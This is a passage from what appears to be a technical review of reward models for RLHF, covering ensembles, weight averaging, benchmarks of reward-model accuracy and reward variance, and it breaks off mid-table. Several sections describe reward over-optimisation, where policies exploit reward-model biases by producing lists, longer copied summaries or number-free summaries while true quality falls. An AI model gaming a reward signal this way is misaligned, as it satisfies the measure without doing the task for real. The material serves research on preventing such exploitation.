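Ensembles did not stop the policies from exploiting biases shared by all their members. After training for helpfulness, about half of one policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task.

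In these cases, disagreement between the reward models did not signal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers where this happens.

A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives an idea of how much shared errors cost. Suppose that each of $m$ members scores the better of two answers 1 point higher on average, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\eta$. The accuracy of the ensemble is then

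$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + \eta(m-1)\big)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ at 1, a single member is 84% accurate and five independent members are 99% accurate. If the correlation is 0.5, five members reach only 90%, and no number of members can exceed 92%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a related result for policies. It treats each reward model as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure might produce. It then compares the policy that is optimal for the mean of $n$ such models with the policy that is optimal for the average of all possible models, and shows that the expected difference in their true reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that average equals the true reward, a growing ensemble removes the harm from individual models' errors, but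 if the training procedure has a consistent bias, the policy converges to one that is optimal for the biased reward. The theorem does not establish how many models are enough in practice, because its bound can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, and the paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

Models from different developers might share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the average log probability that the evaluators assigned to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. It rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Using evaluators with different architectures and pretraining therefore does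 not always prevent over-optimisation. A mixed ensemble of reward models might still do better, because these evaluators were ordinary language models, not reward models trained on preferences, and the policy could influence one of them directly.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of scores has to run every member on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the members' weights instead, which produces a single reward model of the usual size:

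$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ contains all the weights of reward model $i$. The models start from the same pretrained model and train on the same preference pairs, but with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. The team also started them from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run to make them more varied.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a poor model, because the networks can store the same feature in different places and the average then mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning two models from the same pretrained model changes the weights relatively little, so the same features tend to stay in the same places. Ramé and colleagues found that interpolating between the weights of two such reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies,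 weighted in the same proportions. A shared starting point may not be enough when the models then learn different tasks, as with the encoder specialists that Pan failed to merge.

For members with similar weights, averaging weights gives almost the same predictions as averaging scores, but the two methods differ more when the labels contain errors. After the team swapped a quarter of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and ranked unfamiliar summaries more accurately than score averaging did. The team explains this with a simplified network in which one layer detects features and another weights them. If a share $p$ of training runs learn a feature, averaging scores gives it a strength proportional to $p$, whereas averaging weights makes its strength proportional to $p^2$, because it dilutes both layers. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs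 learn keeps a strength of 0.81, while one that 20% learn drops to 0.04. Features that few runs learn, such as those that help a model memorise a wrong label, therefore lose most of their influence.

The team trained summarisation policies with REINFORCE and used a larger, separately pretrained reward model to measure their true reward. Training with two merged reward models gave a higher true reward than training with the average of two models' scores, and merging six did better still. The best policy trained with six merged models beat the supervised starting policy in 99.8% of comparisons and a policy trained with the most accurate single reward model in 79.4%.

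The same language model labelled the preference data and judged those comparisons, so the win rates measure how well the policies satisfied that model, not people. The gain is still striking because merging two reward models raised accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by less than 1 point. Merging seems to have made the reward harder to exploit without making it much better at ranking ordinary answers.

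Weight averaging has two disadvantages compared with averaging scores. It cannot combine models with different architectures or pretraining, which rules out the more varied ensembles, and it produces a single score, so disagreement between models cannot be used as a warning. Weight averaging also keeps any bias that the members share, so if they all favour long summaries, the merged model will too.

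### Accurate members or varied ones

The combined models need to be both accurate and different from one another, and these aims can conflict. Training each model on a different part of the data would make their errors more independent, but Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because reward models trained on less of it performed worse. Ramé and colleagues tried merging checkpoints from a single training run, which takes less compute than training several models but gave worse results, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

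The same tension limited the size of their ensembles. Going from six merged models to ten delayed over-optimisation but did not raise the policy's peak quality, which the team suspects is because the four added models were less accurate than the first six. Adding weaker models for variety may therefore extend stable training without producing a better policy.

### Cost and cheaper designs

The memory and compute needed to average scores grow in proportion to the number of reward models. Five 7-billion-parameter reward models need 70 gigabytes for their weights instead of 14, and each answer needs five passes instead of one. PPO would then hold eight networks in memory instead of four. These demands limited Ramé and colleagues to averaging the scores of only two models when they trained policies. A merged model takes as much compute to train as an ensemble, but no more memory or compute to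 run than a single model.

Pretraining every ensemble member separately takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models, but developers who want larger members with different pretraining would probably have to combine models from different families.

Another way to save memory is to put several heads on one backbone, as in a multi-output reward model, but train them all to predict the same preferences. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with three complete reward models. PPO with either design produced policies with similar true reward, and the three heads reduced over-optimisation compared with a single ordinary reward model. The shared backbone needed one pass through the training data, whereas each complete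 model was trained for three.

Heads on one backbone differ only in how they use the same features, so they are likely to share more errors than separate models do. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a way to keep the heads different from each other. Each head is a small network with its own random starting weights, and the training loss penalises large changes from those weights. The mean of the heads' outputs serves as the reward, and their standard deviation serves as the measure of uncertainty.

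*UMM-RM* (2025) builds variety into the network by converting an ordinary reward model into a mixture of experts, in which parallel sub-networks handle different inputs and a shared expert always contributes a fixed amount. After training, it merges the experts back into an ordinary network, using preference pairs to set their proportions, so that PPO can use the merged model without the mixture's extra computation.

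*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles require too many computing resources for reinforcement learning with large models. It instead trains a single quantile reward model, uses the median as the score, and uses the width of the predicted range as a measure of uncertainty in GRPO. A calibration step adjusts the range so that it covers the observed reward at a chosen rate. Such guarantees normally require new answers to resemble those used for calibration, but the policy's answers become steadily less like them during training.

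## Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

A reward model is accurate if it makes few mistakes about which of two answers is better. Two findings from earlier sections suggest that a more accurate reward model does not always give a better policy. Answer-only judges sometimes trained better policies than reasoning judges despite being less accurate, and scores on *RewardBench 2* hardly predicted which reward models would do well in PPO.

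Studies that directly test this question disagree. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found that better reward models trained better policies, while *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a positive but loose relationship between accuracy and policy quality. Later work has mostly examined which measure of accuracy predicts policy quality. The main examples are *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

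| Study | Policy and algorithm | Reward models | Source of differences in accuracy | Judge of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | T5, three sizes; PPO | Longformer encoders | Length of training | Three other reward models |
| *Elephant in the Room* | Alpaca 7B; PPO | Four public models, about 7B | Different developers and data | Starling-34B, GPT-4 and people |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B; PPO and best-of-N | Ten built on Llama 3 8B | Share of training labels flipped | Each of the ten in turn |
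| Kim and colleagues | Two 7–8B models; PPO and best-of-N | 14 public models | Different developers and data | Correct answers in mathematics |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Four models, 1–3B; RLOO | 13 public models | Chosen for varied benchmark scores | ArmoRM, another reward model |

### The Accuracy Paradox

Chen and colleagues used a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied accuracy by changing the number of training steps. The relevance models were trained for 2 to 2,852 steps and ranged from 49% to 69% accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained T5 policies with PPO, stopping a run if the KL divergence passed a threshold.

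On all three qualities, the best policy was trained with a moderately accurate reward model. The team suggests that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give feedback better suited to the task. But the accuracies were measured on test data, where an overfitted reward model would normally do worse.

The rewards themselves show no common pattern either. For the smallest policy, compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness.

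A more serious problem is the evaluators' accuracy, which was 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, within about a percentage point of the best reward models tested. Random errors would largely average out, but a policy could score well by matching an evaluator's consistent bias.

Training a reward model for longer may widen the spread of its scores as well as change its accuracy, because the usual preference loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores grows. A wider spread would push the policy away from its starting point faster and could make it reach the KL threshold sooner. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of accuracy.

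A moderately accurate reward model could also have come first by chance. If 20 reward models were all equally good for training, the most accurate would come first one time in 20. The result held for all three policy sizes, which makes chance less likely, but the three sizes shared the same evaluators. The policies were also small, and every reward model had the same architecture. The experiment is a reason not to assume that the most accurate reward model is best, but it is weak evidence for deliberately choosing a less accurate one.

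### Better reward models, better policies

*Elephant in the Room* first cleaned HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair four times, and the team kept pairs where it chose the same answer at least three times. In the mixed test set, GPT-4 reversed the human label on 28% of the remaining pairs. Accuracy on this set therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

The team trained Alpaca 7B with PPO for one epoch against each of four reward models. People then compared the policies' answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

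| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned HH-RLHF | RewardBench | Policy's score from Starling-34B | Human judgements: wins | Human judgements: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3 | 59.2 | −8.5 | 51 | 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2 | 66.0 | −8.2 | 58 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0 | 64.0 | −7.7 | 80 | 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2 | 74.7 | −7.5 | 80 | 2 |

The policies rank in the same order as their reward models do for accuracy on the cleaned data, but the gaps differ in size. Ziya and Pythia differ by less than 2 points in accuracy, yet their policies' win rates differ by 22 points. Starling is 6 points more accurate than Pythia, but its policy lost less often without winning more often. RewardBench ranks Ziya and Pythia in the opposite order from their policies. On helpfulness prompts, the Pythia policy outscored the Starling policy, −7.2 to −7.5, although Pythia was 8 points less accurate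 on those prompts.

Average reward during training did not predict policy quality. Starling-7B gave the lowest average reward but produced the best policy, while Beaver-7B gave the highest and produced the worst. The team attributes this to the reward models' inaccuracy, but a simpler explanation is that the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so averages from different reward models are not comparable.

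These results conflict with the Accuracy Paradox less than the titles suggest. Much of the gain came from avoiding two weak reward models, one of which scored below chance on the cleaned data. Chen and colleagues' claim is about the upper end of the accuracy range, where *Elephant in the Room* has only one comparison, between Pythia and Starling. The four reward models also came from different developers, so something other than accuracy may explain part of the ranking.

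### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen and colleagues controlled these differences better. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 checkpoint and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the reference evaluator, with the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairings. They measured the result as

$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

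where $J^*$ is the evaluator's average score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the evaluator itself. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the imperfect reward model, and a negative value means that the policy got worse.

This measure's rank correlation with RewardBench accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. PPO ran without a KL penalty, so the policies could freely exploit the reward models' errors.

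Gao and colleagues' model of noisy scores, in which each additional point of score is worth a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, helps show what accuracy leaves out. Under its assumptions, accuracy $a$ determines that fraction exactly:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})} = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - 0.5)\big)$$

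At 65% accuracy, one point of reward model score corresponds to about 0.21 points of true reward. This rises to 0.5 points at 75% accuracy and about 0.9 at 90%. If all errors were of this kind, a developer could predict from accuracy how much the policy stood to gain.

Wen and colleagues' reward models did not all follow this curve. With one evaluator, the true reward barely fell as best-of-N selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model, including some about as accurate as models in the first group. Errors that appear only on extreme answers have little effect on accuracy measured on ordinary ones.

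Randomly flipped labels also produce errors that are less systematic than those caused by, for example, a preference for long answers. Accuracy might therefore predict a policy's improvement even less well when a developer chooses among public reward models, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* suggests. That paper trained four policies against 13 public reward models, with three runs for each combination, and measured accuracy on the training prompts. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

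### Which answers to test on

One possible reason for these weak correlations is that reward models can solve many test pairs too easily by judging style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, in which a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

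*RM-Bench* uses GPT-4o to write most of both the correct and the incorrect answers, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per prompt. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on the three comparisons in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best overall score, 70.1%, had a hard accuracy of only 46.6%.

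The team looked at four policies that other researchers had trained with PPO, using reward models that differed only in their preference data. Policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat lost less of their Arena-Hard score under style control. Across mathematics, coding and safety, the benchmark correlated with the policies' results at 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the reported p-value of 0.07 fits a sample of about 12 points, which would be four reward models in three domains. For code, the team also used normal accuracy, which compares answers in the same style, instead of the hard accuracy it used for mathematics and safety. The link with style bias is plausible, but four policies are too few to establish it.

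#### Sixteen ways to build a test

Kim and colleagues made a broader comparison in mathematics, where a policy's answer is either right or wrong. They first measured how badly each of 14 reward models over-optimised in best-of-N sampling. For each one, they fitted a curve $g$ to the reward model's score and a curve $f$ to true quality as the selection became stronger, up to the best of 1,024 answers. The degree of over-optimisation is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the true one:

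$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is its largest value. A lower $\gamma$ means the score tracks true quality more closely. $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the PPO policies' results ($r^2$ above 0.7). But measuring it takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so the team looked for a less demanding test that would predict it.

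They tried 16 designs. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ some of them explained for each policy, where 1 is a perfect fit. Strict accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, while average accuracy is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Measure | MetaMATH-Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
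|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair accuracy | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair accuracy | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Pair accuracy | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Average | 0.41 | 0.32 |
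| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row is the design that RewardBench uses for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. The correct answers were human solutions averaging 219 tokens, compared with 407 for GPT-4o's rewrites, while the wrong answers were long, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. Taking the wrong answers from a variety of models fixed most of this, and using several answers per prompt helped further. Restyling a single answer, as *RM-Bench* does, added much less variety and predicted less.

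The better measure of reward model accuracy depended on the algorithm. If a reward model ranks a correct solution above eight of nine wrong ones, its strict accuracy on that prompt is 0 and its average accuracy is 0.89. Strict accuracy matched best-of-N results well but PPO results less well. Best-of-N keeps only the top answer, so one wrong answer with too high a score is enough to spoil the result, whereas PPO learns from all the answers it samples.

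The benchmark designs that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained 83% of the variation in PPO results. Since $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N, a benchmark tuned to match it may be too specific to that method. Kim and colleagues recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, not as the target.

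Mathematics is a favourable case because the true labels are certain. In coding and safety, the team tested nine reward models with best-of-16 sampling only. The reward models' accuracy on three correct and three wrong answers from varied models predicted the results better than RewardBench or *RM-Bench* did. On safety, a higher *RM-Bench* score was associated with worse results.

#### Good answers and familiar prompts

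Wen and colleagues found only mixed support for the idea that testing a reward model on the policy's own answers better predicts the results of optimizing against it. With answers from the Llama policy, the correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original answers, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation with best-of-N results was lower with the policy's answers than with the original ones, at 0.64 compared with 0.75.

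The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most useful pairs compared a high-ranking answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further. Once most of the policy's answers are good, the reward model has to distinguish good from very good, and its accuracy on poor answers no longer matters much.

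Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, or to 0.69 with the best measure of ranking. But more answers take more work to rank, and with a fixed number of human comparisons, the extra answers brought no clear benefit for PPO.

The correlation between reward model accuracy and PPO results also weakened steadily as the team replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. Testing on the same subject did not ensure a strong correlation either. Accuracy on mathematics predicted best-of-N results in mathematics fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation for PPO was only 0.15. This may be because the policy was trained on all the subjects together, so rewards for one subject could affect its answers in another.

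Which model wrote the answers may matter more for training a reward model than for testing it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers from either the policy, Qwen3 8B, or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then trained the policy with GRPO. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the policy's own answers and 22.4% when it was trained on Gemini's. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more objective criteria, stayed at 0.30. Since GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rates, the combined data may have taught the reward model more about GPT-4.1's preferences than about quality.

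### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that some errors barely affect the policy and others can help it. In its simplified setting, where learning about one answer does not affect the others directly, the push on an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. If an answer already scores below the average, giving it a somewhat wrong score usually does little harm, because the policy moves away from it anyway. Errors on very unlikely answers also have little effect, at least for a limited time.

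Errors in a reward model can help because a mediocre answer may crowd out a better one during training. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and all other answers earn −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes the policy toward each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. A less accurate reward model that scored the mediocre answer at −1 would leave only the best answer with a positive push, so it could train a better policy sooner.

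The researchers saw a similar result when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to meet two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half credit, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, but it learned both when only fully correct answers were rewarded. In other cases half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a coarser reward is not always better.

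The paper turns this theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. An example counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x, y^+),\; \bar{r}(x)\big\}$$

where $y^+$ is the best answer, the $y_k^-$ are the worse ones, and $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. If that average is 2, ranking a bad answer with a score of 1 above a good one with a score of 0.5 is forgiven. Ranking a bad answer at 4 above a good one at 3 is not. Measuring it requires sampling from the policy, which costs little compared with a training run.

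Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy, including with a different dataset, a different evaluator and a GPT model as the judge. Giving more weight to likely answers did not consistently help. Even the improved correlations remained below 0.4. The researchers suspect that rankings alone carry too little information because they omit how far apart the scores are.

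Reward models that write out their reasoning can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, which verdict accuracy doesn't detect. *R-Align* (2026) compared two scores on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. The reward models' verdict accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, so there was little variation to correlate with policy quality. The result still suggests that checking the reasoning can distinguish between reward models with similar verdict accuracy.

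### How far accuracy can be trusted

Accuracy is most useful for ruling out poor reward models and for choosing one for best-of-N. It becomes less reliable when the policy trains long enough to produce unfamiliar answers. Wen and colleagues and *RewardBench 2* both found that accuracy was more strongly related to performance under best-of-N than under PPO. These comparisons change both the algorithm and the amount of optimisation, so they don't show how many training steps it takes for accuracy to stop being useful.

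For PPO and similar algorithms, the best-supported test uses the prompts planned for training, with several answers to each that come from different models but are similar in length and style. It should include pairs in which both answers are good, and average the accuracy over all pairs. If the policy is available, harm-aware accuracy is a reasonable addition. Small differences on such a test should not decide the choice of reward model. Of eight reward models from *RewardBench 2*, the one that produced the best policy, by a narrow margin, scored lowest on three benchmarks.

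Benchmark developers have begun to check their tests against trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results better than those of other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures across 12 domains with the results of a full RLHF experiment, in which people on a public platform judged the trained models. Most of the other correlations use a reward model or language model as the judge.

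## Why the spread of scores decides how fast the policy learns

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, the policy learns slowly, even if the scores rank those answers perfectly. This may be one reason for results such as the Accuracy Paradox, where the most accurate reward models did not train the best policies.

Reward variance measures the spread of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the main study of the subject, defines it for a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ as

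$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently. The last form is half the average squared gap between two random answers. Each answer counts in proportion to its probability, so the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another.

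### Why the gradient vanishes

Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. This direction is the gradient:

$$\nabla \bar r = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. Subtracting $\bar r$ makes no difference on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero. A likely answer contributes little if its score is close to the average, and a very unlikely answer contributes little in any case. When nearly all the probability is on answers with nearly equal scores, the whole gradient is therefore small. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound:

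$$\lVert\nabla \bar r\rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}$$

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first identified the problem of vanishing gradients in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. Their bound multiplies the standard deviation to the power 2/3 by the length of the answer and by a measure of how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Neither bound depends on the average score, so the gradient can vanish while the policy's answers are still poor.

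In the following example, a policy chooses among three answers, and two reward models rank them in the same order, with scores that span the same range. The policy has one adjustable number per answer. As before, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average.

| Answer | Probability | Score, model 1 | Push, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Push, model 2 |
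|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −0.123 | 0 | −0.018 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.5 | +0.115 | 0.05 | +0.008 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | +0.008 | 1 | +0.010 |

The reward variance is about 0.065 with model 1 and 0.010 with model 2. If model 1's scores are the true rewards, the true reward initially rises about nine times as fast with model 1 as with model 2.

This advantage may not last, because reward variance indicates how fast the policy learns early on, not which answers it ends up favoring. Model 1 pushes B up 14 times as hard as C, the best answer, whereas model 2 pushes C up slightly harder than B. Training with model 1 could therefore stall on B, the kind of mediocre answer that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* warns about.

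### Three theorems

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves three results about the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the average reward by $\gamma$. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

The first theorem covers any policy that writes one token at a time through a softmax, as language models do:

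$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the variance is averaged over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The team also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly, since a small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove the bound.

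Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. Because this is only a minimum, learning can also be slow when the variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, instead gives a minimum for the improvement. With REINFORCE, the expected improvement in the reward model's score on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, though true quality may not improve.

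The second theorem shows that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model but quickly from an almost completely inaccurate one. It covers only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt, as in the example above. The inaccurate reward model gives one good answer a score of 1 and ranks the rest mostly in the wrong order, with scores near 0. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the time the policy needs to learn from this model is at most proportional to 1 divided by the good answer's starting probability.

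In the proof, the accurate reward model's scores all fall within a tiny range, which a developer could widen by multiplying the scores. The team notes that the slow reward model can also use the full range, if its high scores go to answers the policy almost never writes. Model 2 in the example is like this, so stretching its scores to a standard range would change nothing.

The third theorem, also for tabular policies, is that which reward model works better depends on the starting policy. Suppose two answers are good. One reward model gives the first answer a score of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for the second answer. A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often, but almost never writes the second, learns quickly from the first reward model and can learn arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that writes the second answer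 fairly often but almost never writes the first. Both policies start with the same average true reward, so the difference in speed isn't due to one starting out better.

None of this affects best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. The team proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

### The experiments

The team tested the theory on Pythia, a family of small open language models, using a main policy with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM served as the reference evaluator. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with about 33,000 for training reward models and 8,300 for training policies.

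Five reward models differed only in their training pairs. They used on-policy pairs (both answers written by the starting policy) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the policy's training prompts. This preserved every ranking but left almost no signal on those prompts.

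| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Off-policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

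The team trained policies with RLOO, using three runs per reward model. The shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models whose scores had higher variance. Some of the trained reward models did better than the unmodified ArmoRM for the first couple of epochs, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

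Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who wants to limit how far the policy moves may therefore prefer an accurate reward model, while one with a small training budget may gain more from high reward variance.

After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. The team repeated the experiment in four other settings:

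| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different reference evaluator | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

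Variance alone had by far its strongest result in the main setting. The combined measure was more reliable across settings, except in the last one, where the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance. Variance did predict the gain in the reward model's own score well, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98.

Each correlation is based on only six reward models, so the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1. The shrunken ArmoRM also contributes to the negative correlations for accuracy, because it combines perfect accuracy with slow learning by design. Among the five trained reward models in the main setting, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so comparing these models does not reveal which of the two helped the policy. The shrunken ArmoRM is the best evidence that variance itself has an effect, because the team changed the spread of its scores without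 changing their rankings.

#### The best reward model depends on the policy

The team then used four public reward models to train six policies. Two of the reward models, called GRM, were built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The table shows the average gain in true reward from RLOO, with the largest gain in each row in bold.

| Policy | GRM Gemma 2B | GRM Llama 3B | Tulu 2 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
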